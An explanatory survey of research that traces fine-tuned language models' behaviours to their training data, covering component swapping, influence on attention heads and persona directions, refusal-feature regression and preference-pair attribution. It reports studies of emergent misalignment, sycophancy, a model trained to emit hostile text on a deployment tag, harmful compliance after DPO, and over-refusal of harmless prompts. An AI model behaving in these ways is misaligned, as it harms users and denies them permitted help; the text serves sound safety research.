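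According to *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023), the assumptions about common causes hold in an experiment that randomises both treatment and mediator. Researchers have similar control over a neural network, because they choose the training data and set the component themselves. They can also run the combinations that can't be observed in patients.

The comparison also assumes that the set of examples is the only difference between the training runs. Deleting the set would shorten training, so the researcher should replace it with neutral examples. The researcher should also repeat both runs with several random seeds. Finally, the component must encode information the same way in both models, which is likely but not guaranteed when they share a base model.

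The swap itself must not disrupt the model. One check is to swap in the component from another run that used the same data but a different seed, which should barely change over-refusal. Like any activation patching, the swap does not show where the learning happened. *Weight Patching* treats activation patching as evidence about where an effect flows, and replacing parameters as evidence about where it originates.

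### Published experiments of this shape

No published experiment seems to have retrained a model with and without examples chosen by influence score and then swapped a component in both directions. In *Represented but misread*, Laubrock (2026) came close by exchanging layers between models before and after SFT. The models judged whether German texts were written by people or by AI. The table gives results for the Apertus model on textbook summaries. The score measures how well its answers separated the two kinds of text. A score of 0 means chance performance, and a negative score means the ordering was reversed.

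| First 8 layers | Later 24 layers from the base model | Later 24 layers from the SFT model |
|---|---|---|
| From the base model | 0.43 | 0.59 |
| From the SFT model | −0.50 | −0.04 |

SFT lowered the score by 0.47. Swapping in the SFT model's first 8 layers lowered it by 0.93 when the later layers came from the base model, and by 0.63 when they came from the SFT model. The early layers therefore account for about 200% or about 130% of the drop, depending on which later layers are used. Both shares exceed 100% because changes in the later layers partly offset the damage. These figures may be unreliable because the scores were near chance, where small disturbances can reorder the texts. On a factual task where SFT had little effect, the hybrid models stayed close to the originals.

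This experiment compares a model before and after the whole SFT stage, so it cannot show which examples caused the effect. In a separate study, Laubrock trained another model, OLMo 2, and varied a small part of the data. Every run used the same 20,000 conversations, and some runs added 1,994 judgements of authorship with correct, random or stereotyped labels. Correct labels, all on news articles, improved the model's judgements of newspaper and textbook passages but reversed its ordering of chat messages. Laubrock examined these models with probes but did not patch between them. Patching between them would complete the crossed experiment.

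Asiaee made the measurement missing from the invented example by copying components from a fine-tuned model into its base model. The method comes from *Fine-Tuning Enhances Existing Mechanisms* (2024), where copying one group of attention heads was enough to raise Llama-7B to the performance of two fine-tuned versions. In Pythia-410M, Asiaee found that 5 of 408 components recovered 93% of the gain from fine-tuning on MMLU but only 34% on grade-school maths problems. On biomedical questions, five components recovered 103% of the gain, which is another sign that these percentages are not shares of a whole.

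The choice of proxy matters here too. Asiaee measured the gain as the increase in the average log-probability of the reference answer and its end marker. On MMLU, 89% of the gain came from the end marker and accuracy stayed near chance, so the five components mainly explain how the model learned to stop. Locating the gain also did not help in choosing where to train. On the maths problems, small adapters did slightly worse in blocks chosen by patching than in random blocks, much as localisation failed to predict the best layer for editing facts.

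Other experiments also vary both the data and the component, but differently. Drake and Eberstadt had matched sets of good and bad medical advice, but they ablated or steered along a direction instead of setting it to its value in the model trained on good advice. Kaplan and colleagues crossed unknown facts with frozen parameters, so they intervened on learning instead of on the finished model.

*How Post-Training Influences Verbalized Algorithmic Computation in Language Models* (2026) tested all four combinations of an SFT model and a later checkpoint on arithmetic problems and controlled for disruption from the swap. The main effects failed the study's preset checks. With 15 pairs of problems, the estimates were too imprecise to rule out moderate effects.

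### Choosing the next test

| Result | What it suggests | Next test |
|---|---|---|
| Deleting the examples changes nothing, but ablating the component ends the behaviour | Many examples train the same component, or it was there before fine-tuning | Delete larger groups, with a random-removal control, and test the component in the base model |
| Deleting the examples ends the behaviour, but ablating the component changes nothing | Other components can take over, or the researcher chose the wrong one | Ablate several components together, and copy each into the model trained without the examples |
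| Both end the behaviour | The examples may act through the component, or each may matter for a separate reason | Run the crossed experiment |
| Neither changes the behaviour | The cause may lie in other examples and components, or be spread widely | Check the base model for the behaviour, and test both methods on a behaviour with a known cause |
| Resetting the component and copying it in give different shares | The component interacts with other changes | Report all four cells, and check whether the interaction remains on the log-odds scale |
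| The two methods choose different examples to delete or rewrite | A real conflict | Retrain on each choice with several seeds, alongside a random choice |

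## How can training influence be measured on an internal component?

A crossed experiment needs a set of examples that might act through the chosen component. Influence functions can help to find one, because their derivation works for any number that changes smoothly with the parameters, whether or not it describes the model's output. The number could be the attention that one head pays to a certain word, or the distance of an activation along a direction. If $c(\theta)$ is such a measure of a component, the influence of training example $z$ on it is

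$$\mathcal{I}_c(z) = -\nabla c(\theta^*)^\top H^{-1}\,\nabla \ell(z,\theta^*).$$

A positive score predicts that giving $z$ more weight would raise $c$. For over-refusal, $c$ could be the average activation along a refusal direction on harmless prompts. Unlike a behaviour proxy built from stock refusals, this activation doesn't depend on which refusals the researcher wrote down. The score estimates only the effect of the data on the component, so the researcher still needs ablation or steering to show that the component controls the behaviour.

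Two methods from 2026 use this idea. Mechanistic Data Attribution suits components with their own weights, such as attention heads, and Concept Influence suits directions. A third method, *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution*, extends the idea to a fitted rule that links many features to refusal.

### Tracing an attention head to its data

*Mechanistic Data Attribution* (Chen, Luo and Pan, 2026) studies how induction heads form during pretraining. An induction head continues patterns from earlier in the text. If a passage has mentioned Ada Lovelace, the head makes "Lovelace" more likely after the next "Ada".

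In the first of the method's three stages, the researcher locates the component and decides how to measure it. Chen and colleagues fed each model random token sequences, each repeated once, and looked for heads that attended from a token in the repeat to the token that had followed it the first time. They tracked the strength of this attention through training to find the period when the head formed. They also chose a differentiable probe function, $f_{\text{probe}}$, which measures how much the head's output directly raises the score of the token to be copied.

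In the second stage, the researcher computes the influence of each training sample on the probe function, using only the component's own parameters $\theta_c$:

$$\mathcal{I}_{\text{MDA}}(z) = -\nabla_{\theta_c}\ell(z)^\top\, \hat H_{\theta_c}^{-1}\, \nabla_{\theta_c} f_{\text{probe}}(\theta).$$

For an induction head, $\theta_c$ consists of four weight matrices. The query and key matrices determine where the head attends, and the value and output matrices determine what it copies. The EK-FAC approximation of the curvature, $\hat H_{\theta_c}$, covers only these matrices, so the calculation takes much less compute than one for the whole model. In the third stage, the researcher inspects the top-ranked samples, then deletes or repeats them and retrains the model.

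### Faster or slower, but the same head

Chen and colleagues ran these tests on four Pythia models with 14 to 160 million parameters. In the smallest model, they scored all 1,024,000 samples from the 1,000 training steps in which the head formed, then selected the 100,000 with the highest scores. Deleting the selected samples delayed or weakened the head's formation, and inserting extra copies sped it up. Deleting or inserting the same number of random samples had almost no effect. The pattern was similar in the larger models and for previous-token heads, which attend to the token just before the current one.

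Many of the top-ranked samples looked like junk, including XML files with long runs of repeated code, LaTeX, and strings such as "AczgAczgAczg". But repetition alone did not explain their effect. Chen and colleagues built a control set that matched the selected samples in repeated two- and three-token sequences, among other properties, and it helped the head less.

The head's final strength hardly depended on these samples. Models trained with the deletions and models trained with the extra copies eventually reached similar attention scores. In another run, the researchers ignored a random 95% of the samples during the critical period, and the head still grew stronger. They conclude that the head forms because of the training data as a whole, and that the top-ranked samples mainly affect how quickly it forms. *Attributing Learned Concepts in Neural Networks to Training Data* (2023) had similarly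 found that no small set of examples was critical for learning a concept in a network's hidden layers.

Samples chosen for one induction head in the 14-million-parameter model also had high influence scores for the other induction heads, but scores about ten times lower for most other heads. So the ranking identifies data that teach copying, which several heads can learn. In the 160-million-parameter model, an intervention weakened some heads while strengthening others. A researcher who tracked only one weakened head could wrongly conclude that the model had lost the ability to copy, when that ability had moved to other heads.

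The models' ability to use earlier text to predict later text rose and fell with the induction heads. Chen and colleagues call this causal evidence that the heads support the ability, though they accept that a hidden common cause is possible. Repetitive data could also improve the use of context through other parts of the network. Resetting the heads in the retrained models, as in a crossed experiment, would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

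Gordon, Baker and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Spectroscopy*, estimate a similar quantity with the same sampling approach as Bayesian influence functions:

$$\chi_C(z) = -\mathrm{Cov}\big[\phi_C(\theta),\; \ell(z,\theta)-L(\theta)\big],$$

where $\phi_C$ is a measure of component $C$, $z$ is a token in its context, and $L$ is the average loss. Gordon and colleagues calculated this covariance for every attention head in Pythia-14M on 780,000 tokens, which gave each token a profile of responses across the heads. Grouping similar profiles produced 510 interpretable clusters, such as variable names in mathematics, and half of them matched an SAE feature in a larger Pythia model. This approach doesn't require the researcher to choose a head in advance, but it too has been applied to pretraining.

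### What does not carry over to fine-tuning

An induction head forms from almost nothing within a short period, so the change to be traced to the training data is clear. But a model already has most of the components it will use when SFT begins. Fine-tuning may strengthen an existing head or change how other parts of the model respond to it, and there may be no sharp rise to mark the critical period.

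The convergence result may not carry over to SFT either. A delayed head can catch up in pretraining because suitable text keeps appearing for many thousands of steps. SFT often stops after one or a few passes through a small dataset, so a component that develops slowly may still be weak when training ends. On the other hand, if hundreds of SFT examples teach the same thing, removing the top-ranked ones may not even slow the component's development.

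Rankings may also transfer less well between models. Chen and colleagues generated synthetic data from patterns in the 14-million-parameter model's top samples, and these data strengthened induction heads in all four models. In the largest model, they worked better than data based on that model's own top samples. In SFT on bad advice, by contrast, Paulo and colleagues found that the influence scores of different models were sometimes negatively correlated. Copying repeated text may be nearly the same skill in every language model, while the effect of bad advice depends on what a model has already learned.

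Restricting the formula to the component's own parameters also misses training's effect on the component's input. Suppose a head's output is $u \times w$, where $u = 2$ is a signal from an earlier layer and $w = 3$ is the head's own weight. Training on one example raises $u$ by 0.1 and $w$ by 0.01. The output rises by about $3 \times 0.1 + 2 \times 0.01 = 0.32$, but the restricted formula counts only the 0.02 from the change in $w$. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that their method leaves out such indirect effects. They chose not to sum influence along the whole path because that would mix the data that shape the head with the data that shape the parts feeding it. The omission could be serious for SFT, since Zhou found that changes in the later layers of instruction-tuned models often depend on changes in the earlier ones.

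Evidence from larger models is also limited. Chen and colleagues computed scores for OLMo-2 models with 1 and 7 billion parameters, but they only inspected the top-ranked samples and did not retrain the models. Computing the scores for the larger model took 384 GPU-hours.

### Influence on a direction

A direction in the residual stream has no weights of its own, because every earlier layer contributes to the activation along it. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, therefore compute influence through the earlier layers as well. Their measure is the activation at a chosen layer, $a$, projected onto a direction $v$ on a test input:

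$$f_v(\theta) = v \cdot a(x_{\text{test}};\theta).$$

The direction can come from a probe, an SAE or a persona vector. Runjin Chen, Andy Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors in 2025 as directions for character traits, such as being evil or sycophantic. According to *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), the procedure for finding one needs only a written description of the trait. It generates responses with and without the trait, then takes the difference in mean activations between the two sets.

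The test inputs in Kowal and colleagues' experiments are the fine-tuned model's responses that a judge rated highest for the trait. An ordinary influence function would identify training examples that make the exact words of those responses more likely, while Concept Influence identifies training examples that raise the activation along $v$ when the model processes those responses.

One test response gave violent advice about revenge and also mentioned identity checks and speech laws. Kowal and colleagues grouped the training examples by the SAE features they activated and added up each group's influence. The top groups concerned legal terms, tax relief and food under the ordinary influence function, but slavery, conspiracy theories and crime under Concept Influence. This is a single example, but filtering whole groups of data also changed the model's evil score more when the groups were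 ranked by Concept Influence.

The score misses the effects of training on layers after the chosen one. Parameters in those layers cannot affect $f_v$, so its gradients with respect to them are zero, and EK-FAC ignores interactions between layers. If an example taught later layers to respond more strongly to an unchanged signal along $v$, the score would not count that effect.

### From an influence function to a dot product

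Concept Influence takes as long to compute as an ordinary influence function. Kowal and colleagues show that two much faster scores are approximations of it. Let $J_x$ be the Jacobian, a matrix that records how each parameter affects each number in the activation on input $x$. By the chain rule, the gradient of $f_v$ is $J_{\text{test}}^\top v$. For the parameters up to the chosen layer, the gradient of the training loss is $J_z^\top g_z$, where $g_z = \nabla_a \ell(z)$ is the gradient with respect to the activation. The influence is then

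$$\mathcal{I}_v(z) = -\,v^\top J_{\text{test}}\, H^{-1} J_z^\top\, g_z.$$

Kowal and colleagues leave out the minus sign, but keeping it makes the later steps easier to follow, because $-g_z$ is the direction in which training on $z$ would push the activation.

**Replace the curvature with the identity matrix.** This leaves

$$-\,v^\top M g_z, \qquad M = J_{\text{test}} J_z^\top.$$

Without the curvature correction, features common to most of the data count for more than they should.

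**Replacing $M$ with the identity matrix** leaves $-v^\top g_z$, which doesn't depend on the test input. $M$ measures how much a parameter update that changes the activation on the training example also changes it on the test input. In the associative memory that Kaplan and colleagues used to explain forgetting, the activation is a matrix times a key, and $M$ is the overlap between the training and test keys times the identity. Setting $M$ to the identity therefore treats every overlap as 1, even when the two texts are unrelated.

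**Replace the gradient with a difference between two activations.** If $y$ is the training response and $y'$ is the response that the model would have written to the same prompt, the score becomes

$$v^\top\big[a(x,y) - a(x,y')\big].$$

This is the projection difference, which the persona vectors paper introduced for screening training data. It assumes that training pushes the activation from the model's usual response towards the training response. This assumption is the least rigorous step in the derivation. The gradient describes a change that would make the training response more likely, while the difference compares the activations that two finished texts produce, so the two may point in the same direction but don't have to.

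The vector filter, $v^\top a(x,y)$, drops the model's own response from the projection difference and measures only how strongly the training text activates the direction. Suppose one training example is a villain's monologue with a projection of 5 along an "evil" direction. The model's own answer to that prompt would also have been a monologue with a projection of 5, so training on the example changes the model little. Another example gives harmful medical advice with a projection of 3, where the model's own answer would have had a projection of 1. The projection differences are 0 and 2, so the projection difference ranks the medical advice first, while the vector filter ranks the monologue first.

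Kowal and colleagues timed all four methods on 1,000 training examples.

| Method | What it needs for each training example | Time |
|---|---|---|
| Influence function | Loss gradient for the parameters | 1,161 seconds |
| Concept Influence | Loss gradient for the parameters | 1,170 seconds |
| Projection difference | Activations for the training response and a newly generated one | 142 seconds |
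| Vector filter | Activations for the training response | 57 seconds |

The times for the gradient methods leave out the time needed to approximate the inverse Hessian, so the real gap is larger. The two faster methods also use only the base model, so a developer can screen data before fine-tuning.

### Tests on misaligned data

Kowal and colleagues tested the four methods on emergent misalignment in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B. They used four datasets: extreme opinions, bad medical advice, insecure code and mistaken solutions to grade-school maths problems. Half the examples in each dataset were harmless. They fine-tuned the models with LoRA, ranked the data, removed the highest- or lowest-ranked examples and retrained. A language model then scored the models' answers from 0 to 100 for evil or sycophancy.

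For the evil trait in Qwen, Concept Influence beat ordinary influence functions on all four datasets. Training on only the top-ranked examples often made the model worse than training on the full dataset. For insecure code, training on the full dataset produced an evil score of about 1, while training on a subset chosen by influence produced a score of about 10. Part of this increase is expected because half of the full dataset was harmless, and a good ranking leaves that half out.

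Paulo and colleagues avoided this problem by fine-tuning OLMo 3 7B only on bad career advice. About 45% of the model's answers were misaligned. Removing a random 20% of the examples barely changed that rate, removing the 20% with the highest influence scores lowered it to about 40%, and removing the 20% with the lowest scores raised it to almost 55%. They repeated each condition with 12 combinations of starting weights and data order. The scores therefore distinguished between examples even though all of them were harmful. But these were gradient scores for whole responses, so the experiment doesn't show whether scores for a direction would work as well.

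In Kowal and colleagues' tests, the faster methods did well when the training data resembled the evaluation. For the evil trait in Qwen, they beat influence functions on the opinions and medical advice data. On the maths mistakes data, the vector filter sometimes failed completely to find the harmful examples, and the projection difference was less reliable than influence functions.

Comparing training responses with the model's own seemed to help most with sycophancy. Qwen was already somewhat sycophantic before fine-tuning, and the projection difference, which makes this comparison, was the best method on opinions and medical advice. Kowal and colleagues suggest that it worked because it finds examples that would increase the trait, not examples that only show it. In Llama, influence functions did worse than the direction-based methods for both traits.

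In a separate experiment, Kowal and colleagues searched for a behaviour without specifying it in advance. They fine-tuned a 33-million-parameter model to produce hostile text whenever a deployment tag appeared, used crosscoders to find features that were new after fine-tuning, and ranked the training data by influence on those features. The ranking separated examples containing the tag from the rest with an area under the precision–recall curve of 0.946. This was an easy case because the tag and its responses were very distinctive, but it shows that comparing two models can supply the direction.

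### Two notions of influence

Concept Influence and ordinary influence functions use the same training gradients and curvature approximation, but they explain different quantities. On the three datasets other than medical advice, the correlation between their scores was only 0.37 to 0.45. Paulo and colleagues found correlations of 0.75 to 0.85 between influence scores from the same model trained with different random seeds. The models and data were different, but the gap suggests that changing the quantity being explained alters a ranking much more than rerunning the training does.

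Concept Influence, the projection difference and the vector filter generally agreed with one another more than the two faster methods agreed with influence functions. Kowal and colleagues conclude that there are two notions of influence. One is how an example would change the parameters, and therefore the model's predictions, and the other is how closely an example matches a concept.

Agreement among the three methods based on a direction is weak evidence that they are right, because they share the direction. If the "evil" vector mostly captured a harsh tone, all three would rank harshly worded examples highly. Checking a ranking against labels is not enough either. Paulo and colleagues tested how well two methods identified the bad examples in a mixture of good and bad advice. The safety classifier WildGuard had an area under the ROC curve of 0.9998, compared with 0.917 for EK-FAC, yet filtering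 with EK-FAC changed misalignment at least as much as filtering with WildGuard. As in Rosser and Lee's test with financial advice, it took retraining to find out which ranking was more useful.

### A trade-off in ordinary conversations

Kowal and colleagues also tested the methods on OASST1, a collection of conversations that volunteers wrote to train assistants. About 2–3% of the text is toxic. They fine-tuned the base version of Qwen2-7B on the English conversations, then on subsets that each method ranked as least likely to make the model evil. They measured capability with a benchmark that tests instruction-following in long conversations, and harm with the same evil score as before.

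| Training data | Capability | Harm score |
|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 38 | about 0.5 |
| All conversations | 67 | about 2.3 |
| The 5% that the vector filter ranked safest | 67 | 0.8 |

Full SFT improved capability but made the model slightly more harmful. The vector filter kept all of the capability gain while adding about a sixth as much harm, and it gave the best overall results of the four methods. Concept Influence did slightly worse than influence functions on the smallest subsets but better on subsets larger than 10% of the data.

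The paper doesn't report a run on a random 5% of the data, so the filter may explain only part of the result. A random subset might also have reached a capability of 67 if the base model already had the ability and needed only a few conversations to show it. It might also have caused less harm because there was less training, as in Rosser and Lee's random-removal control. The comparison between the four methods is more reliable because it can be made at equal subset sizes.

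### Why the crudest score won, and where it fails

The vector filter ignores the curvature, the test input, the gradient and the model's own response. This may have mattered little on OASST1, because toxic conversations tend to look toxic, so the text itself activates an "evil" direction. The task was also easier because a method that keeps only 5% of the data can wrongly reject many harmless conversations and still succeed, as long as it rejects the harmful ones.

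The other methods may have added poor information here. The projection difference depends on the model's own responses, and a base model that has not yet learned to act as an assistant may answer erratically. The gradient methods start from the fine-tuned model's most evil responses, but the average score was only 2.3 out of 100, so there may have been few clear cases to use. Each method also adds its own approximation error.

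In the maths mistakes, by contrast, the harm is not visible in the text. In one example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the response calculates May's sales as 48 × 2 = 96. This calculation does not resemble cruelty, so its projection along an evil direction should be small. Training on many such answers can still make a model more evil on unrelated questions. To predict this, a score has to estimate how an update on one kind of text changes the activation on another, and $M$ contains this information. Kowal and colleagues therefore recommend gradient methods when the training data and the behaviour of concern are far apart, and faster methods when they are close.

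Minegishi and colleagues argue in *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) that such distant effects arise because strengthening one feature through fine-tuning also strengthens features whose directions overlap with it. They found that the features in data that caused misalignment were closer to harmful features than those in data that did not. Filtering out the data closest to harmful features reduced misalignment more than removing data at random, and about as much as filtering with a language-model judge.

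Filtering training data using a direction for a behaviour doesn't always work. Goodfire's *Probe-Based Data Attribution* reports that a probe found the preference data that had taught OLMo 2 7B to comply with certain harmful requests, and that retraining without that data significantly reduced the compliance. But this approach mostly failed on the broad SFT habits that Rosser and Lee studied, perhaps because those habits come from the whole dataset.

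The direction also has to be one that the fine-tuning used. Nadaf describes a result by Drake and Eberstadt in which LoRA training on insecure code shifted a 32-billion-parameter model's activations along a misalignment persona direction. The shift became less aligned with that direction as the adapter's rank increased, and full fine-tuning on the same data did not produce this shift. Kowal and colleagues used LoRA in their misalignment tests, so their rankings might be less useful for a fully fine-tuned model.

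## Can a combined method show which examples changed refusal, and through which features?

Refusal may depend on many features at once, so tracing training data to one attention head or one direction could miss much of what fine-tuning changed. Reza Habibi, Darian Lee and Magy Seif El-Nasr designed *Symbolic Mechanistic Data Attribution* (SMDA) to cover several features together. They fit a simple rule that predicts refusal from 75 SAE features, then estimated how each SFT example would change the rule.

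### A rule that predicts refusal

Habibi and colleagues first looked for the layer of Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct where a refusal direction had the clearest effect. At layer 10, ablating the direction stopped the model from refusing any of 16 harmful prompts, and adding it made the model refuse 15 of 16 harmless ones. They trained an SAE with 12,288 features on that layer and kept the 75 whose average activation differed by more than 0.1 between harmful and harmless prompts. GPT-5.4-mini labelled each feature by comparing prompts that activated it strongly with prompts that didn't.

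They then ran several thousand evaluation prompts through the model. Let $X$ be the matrix of feature activations, with one row per prompt and one column per feature, and let $Y$ list the log-probability that the model begins its response with "I can't". Ridge regression, a form of linear regression that penalises large coefficients, gives

$$W = U^{-1}X^\top Y, \qquad U = X^\top X + \lambda I.$$

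The number $\lambda$ sets the strength of the penalty. Each entry of $W$ is the coefficient of one feature, and a higher coefficient means the rule predicts refusal more strongly when that feature is active.

The rule is a rough model of refusal. "I can't" captures only about 88% of the model's refusals, and accuracy on held-out prompts was modest.

| Evaluation prompts | Always guessing the more common outcome | Fitted rule |
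|---|---|---|
| Harmful only | 62.6% | 67.3% |
| Harmful only, half of them refused | 50.0% | 63.9% |
| Harmful and harmless | 68.0% | 69.6% |

The coefficients are also hard to interpret because the regression has no intercept (a constant that the rule would predict when no feature is active). Log-probabilities are never positive and SAE activations are never negative, so many coefficients must be negative for the rule to produce scores near −28, its cut-off between answering and refusing. A negative coefficient therefore doesn't necessarily mean that a feature discourages refusal.

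Habibi and colleagues interpret several negative coefficients on harm-related features as gaps in the model's safety training. They have separate evidence for one of these features, which responds to requests to characterise religious or ethnic groups. The model refused 32% of the 50 prompts that activated this feature most, compared with a baseline of 43%.

### One simulated training step

The training set had 200 pairs. Half were harmful requests with refusals, and half were ordinary instructions with answers. For each pair, the researchers started from the original model, took one gradient step on that pair alone, and ran the evaluation prompts again. The step can change the rule in two ways. It can change the feature activations by $\Delta X$, and it can change the refusal log-probabilities by $\Delta Y$. To first order, the coefficients change by

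$$\Delta W \approx U^{-1}\big[X^\top(\Delta Y - \Delta X\,W) + \Delta X^\top E\big], \qquad E = Y - XW.$$

Here $E$ lists the rule's errors on the evaluation prompts.

The terms containing $\Delta X$ give the effect of changed features, and the term containing $\Delta Y$ gives the effect of a changed tendency to refuse.

Suppose there is one feature, $\lambda$ is zero, and two prompts have activations of 1 and 2 and log-probabilities of −10 and −20. Then $U = 5$ and $W = -10$. If a training step raises both log-probabilities by 1, the formula gives $\Delta W = (1 + 2)/5 = 0.6$. If the step instead raises both activations by 0.1 and leaves the log-probabilities unchanged, the formula again gives $\Delta W = 0.6$, although the model is no more likely to refuse either prompt.

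The split is useful because only the part of a coefficient's rise that comes from $\Delta Y$ reflects a change in how likely the model is to refuse. Habibi and colleagues describe any rise as a push toward refusal. For the feature about religious and ethnic groups, refusals of harmful requests and answers to ordinary ones changed the activations by similar amounts. The refusals raised the feature's coefficient more because they had a larger effect on the log-probabilities.

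### Following one training pair

One pair combines the request "Compose a story about murdering a warthog" with a refusal. The table shows its estimated effect on five features. The z-score is how many standard deviations the effect is from the average effect of the other pairs on the same feature.

| Feature | Change in coefficient | z-score |
|---|---|---|
| Violent or sadistic scenes | +0.298 | 2.88 |
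| Characterising religious or ethnic groups | +0.532 | 2.03 |
| Fraud, hoaxes and misinformation | +0.463 | −1.88 |
| Permission to use copyrighted work | −0.126 | 1.88 |
| Trivia and everyday queries | +0.944 | 1.78 |

The feature for violent scenes has the highest z-score, which fits the request. The other changes look unintended, since the story has nothing to do with religion or trivia. The trivia feature increases the most of the five, which could contribute to over-refusal if the increase reflects a real change in the model.

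Habibi and colleagues highlight the fall in the copyright coefficient as a side effect in the opposite direction, toward answering. But its z-score is positive, so the average pair lowered that coefficient even more. The same caution applies to their example of a badly calibrated pair, a refused question about sexual anatomy. That pair's largest effect was to raise the coefficient of a feature for general harmless questions by 2.37, but the z-score was only 0.46, so many other pairs had a similar effect.

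Some of this apparent interference between features may come from the regression's lack of an intercept. If a training step makes "I can't" more likely by the same amount on every prompt, the regression can fit that change only by raising most of its coefficients, including those of unrelated features. An intercept would absorb the uniform change and leave the effects specific to each feature.

### Removing the flagged pairs

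Habibi and colleagues tested whether these estimates can improve a training set by removing suspicious pairs in two ways and retraining the model. The automatic filter scored each pair by $\sum_j \Delta W_j W_j$. It flagged refusals that scored further from refusal than the median ordinary pair, and ordinary pairs that scored closer to refusal than the median refusal. It flagged 86 pairs. If the score could not distinguish refusals from ordinary pairs, the filter would flag about 100, so the score barely separated them.

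One reason may be that the score measures whether a step strengthens the existing rule, not whether it makes refusal more likely. If a coefficient rises from −3 to −2, the rule predicts refusal more strongly than before, but the feature contributes 1 × (−3) = −3 to the score, because the change is multiplied by the old coefficient.

For the second filter, two of the researchers reviewed 48 refusals that had moved the rule most strongly in the unexpected direction. They looked at the ten features each refusal influenced most, and marked the refusal for removal if none of those features was both relevant to the request and pushed the right way. This removed 34 refusals. The two reviewers agreed only moderately (Cohen's kappa 0.57).

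A language model then judged the first 30 tokens of each retrained model's responses to 100 harmful and 100 harmless prompts. Recall is the share of harmful prompts refused, and precision is the share of refusals that were appropriate. The last column is calculated from these two figures.

| Training data | Refusals and ordinary answers | Accuracy | Recall | Precision | Harmless prompts refused |
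|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 0.850 | 0.74 | 0.949 | 4 |
| All 200 pairs | 100 and 100 | 0.795 | 0.97 | 0.719 | 38 |
| After automatic removals | 53 and 61 | 0.800 | 0.96 | 0.727 | 36 |
| After human-reviewed removals | 66 and 100 | 0.840 | 0.96 | 0.774 | 28 |

Training on all 200 pairs made the model refuse 23 more harmful prompts and 34 more harmless ones, so its overall accuracy fell. After the human-reviewed removals, the model again answered ten of the harmless prompts but refused one fewer harmful prompt. Its accuracy was still just below that of the original model, which refused far fewer harmful prompts but hardly ever refused a harmless one.

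The improvement may have little to do with which refusals the reviewers chose. They removed 34 refusals and no ordinary answers, which reduced the share of refusals in the data from 50% to 40%, and a model trained on proportionally fewer refusals would probably refuse less anyway. The automatic filter removed 47 refusals but also 39 ordinary answers, so the balance stayed nearly even and the results hardly changed. Removing 34 refusals at random would show how much of the gain comes from the balance alone, but the study has no such control.

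Each condition also had only one training run, and the prompts used to select pairs overlapped with those used for evaluation. The smaller training sets meant fewer training steps, but that may matter less. Paulo and colleagues found almost no difference when they repeated examples to keep the number of steps constant in their filtering experiments on bad advice.

A second evaluation, on 5,000 prompts, used the probability of "I can't" instead of the written responses. The human-reviewed removals again raised precision (from 0.768 to 0.819), but recall fell further, from 0.983 to 0.942. These figures are harder to trust because they imply that the original model gave "I can't" an average probability of 63% on harmful prompts. That is difficult to reconcile with Habibi and colleagues' explanation for the rule's cut-off of −28 (a probability below one in a trillion), which is that log-probabilities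 were low even on prompts that the model refused. The judged responses are therefore the better evidence.

The method also can't assign credit to something that all the refusals share. The researchers began every refusal with "I can't provide this." so that the data would match their proxy. In Kim and Kim's experiment with the balloon question, removing a stock opening like this greatly reduced over-refusal. The shared sentence could have caused many of the 38 refusals of harmless prompts, but comparing one pair with another would not reveal this.

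### Matching a behaviour change to preference pairs

Goodfire's probe-based attribution, by Frank Xiao and Santiago Aranguri, starts from a change in behaviour that has already happened. They studied direct preference optimisation (DPO), a form of preference training, rather than SFT. DPO trains a model on two responses to the same prompt, making the accepted response more likely relative to the rejected one. After DPO, OLMo 2 7B complied with some harmful requests that it had previously refused, but only when the request included an instruction about format, such as a word limit.

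The researchers wanted to find the preference pairs that had caused this. They used Grok 4 to generate 8,000 harmful requests and kept 150 on which only the model trained with DPO, given a format instruction, produced a harmful response. For each request $x_k$, they took one response from before DPO and one from after it, ran both through the model from before DPO, and averaged the activations over the tokens. The average difference is the behaviour vector. They made a similar vector for every preference pair by subtracting the rejected response's activations from the accepted one's:

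$$b = \frac{1}{150}\sum_{k}\big[a(x_k, y_k^{\text{after}}) - a(x_k, y_k^{\text{before}})\big], \qquad d_i = a(x_i, y_i^{\text{accepted}}) - a(x_i, y_i^{\text{rejected}}).$$

Here $a$ is the average activation at layer 20. Each pair's score is the cosine similarity between $b$ and $d_i$. This extends the idea behind persona vectors from character traits to any observed change in behaviour.

If $b$ is (3, 4), a pair whose difference is (6, 8) scores 1 because the difference points in the same direction as $b$. Swapping the pair's accepted and rejected responses gives (−6, −8), which scores −1. Removing a pair takes away its push toward the behaviour, while swapping its labels reverses that push.

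Before using the vector to rank data, Xiao and Aranguri added it to the pre-DPO model's activations. The model then complied with harmful requests that included a format instruction, while its responses to plain harmful requests hardly changed. The vector can therefore produce the behaviour, including its dependence on the instruction. SMDA's 75 features have not been tested this way, because the interventions at layer 10 used a single refusal direction.

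In the five highest-scoring pairs, the accepted response complied with a harmful or explicit request and the rejected one refused. In the five lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response refused and the rejected one complied. The dataset therefore included examples favouring each behaviour, and not every refusal was sensible. In one of the lowest-scoring pairs, the accepted response declined to write a sarcastic critique of a children's television programme.

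### How much the ranking helped

Xiao and Aranguri repeated DPO after either removing the 30,000 highest-scoring pairs out of 378,000 or swapping their labels. On 120 held-out prompts from real conversations, removal reduced the rate of harmful responses by 63%, and swapping reduced it by 78%. They also removed the same numbers of random pairs as a control, which the SMDA study lacks. Swapping slightly lowered scores on grade-school maths, and both edits slightly increased over-refusal.

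Another intervention removed every pair that contained a response from any of four language models, out of the 20 that had generated the dataset. This reduced harmful responses by 84% without a significant loss in maths. However, it probably removed much more data than the first filter, which removed 8% of the pairs. If all 20 models had contributed equally, this intervention would have removed about 37%.

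The vector did better than the alternatives when the researchers removed 30,000 pairs. When they removed the smallest number, 3,000, a language-model judge and a gradient method reduced the behaviour more than the vector did. The judge compared the toxicity of the two responses in each pair and may have been best at finding the most blatant cases.

The gradient method was a version of LESS adapted to DPO. Its results on the larger removals may have been weaker because format influences gradients. Kim and colleagues found this influence in OLMo models before SFT, after SFT and after DPO. They also cite He and colleagues, who searched harmless data for examples with gradients similar to those of harmful examples and mostly found lists, bullet points and maths questions. Xiao and Aranguri did not test whether format explains the weaker results.

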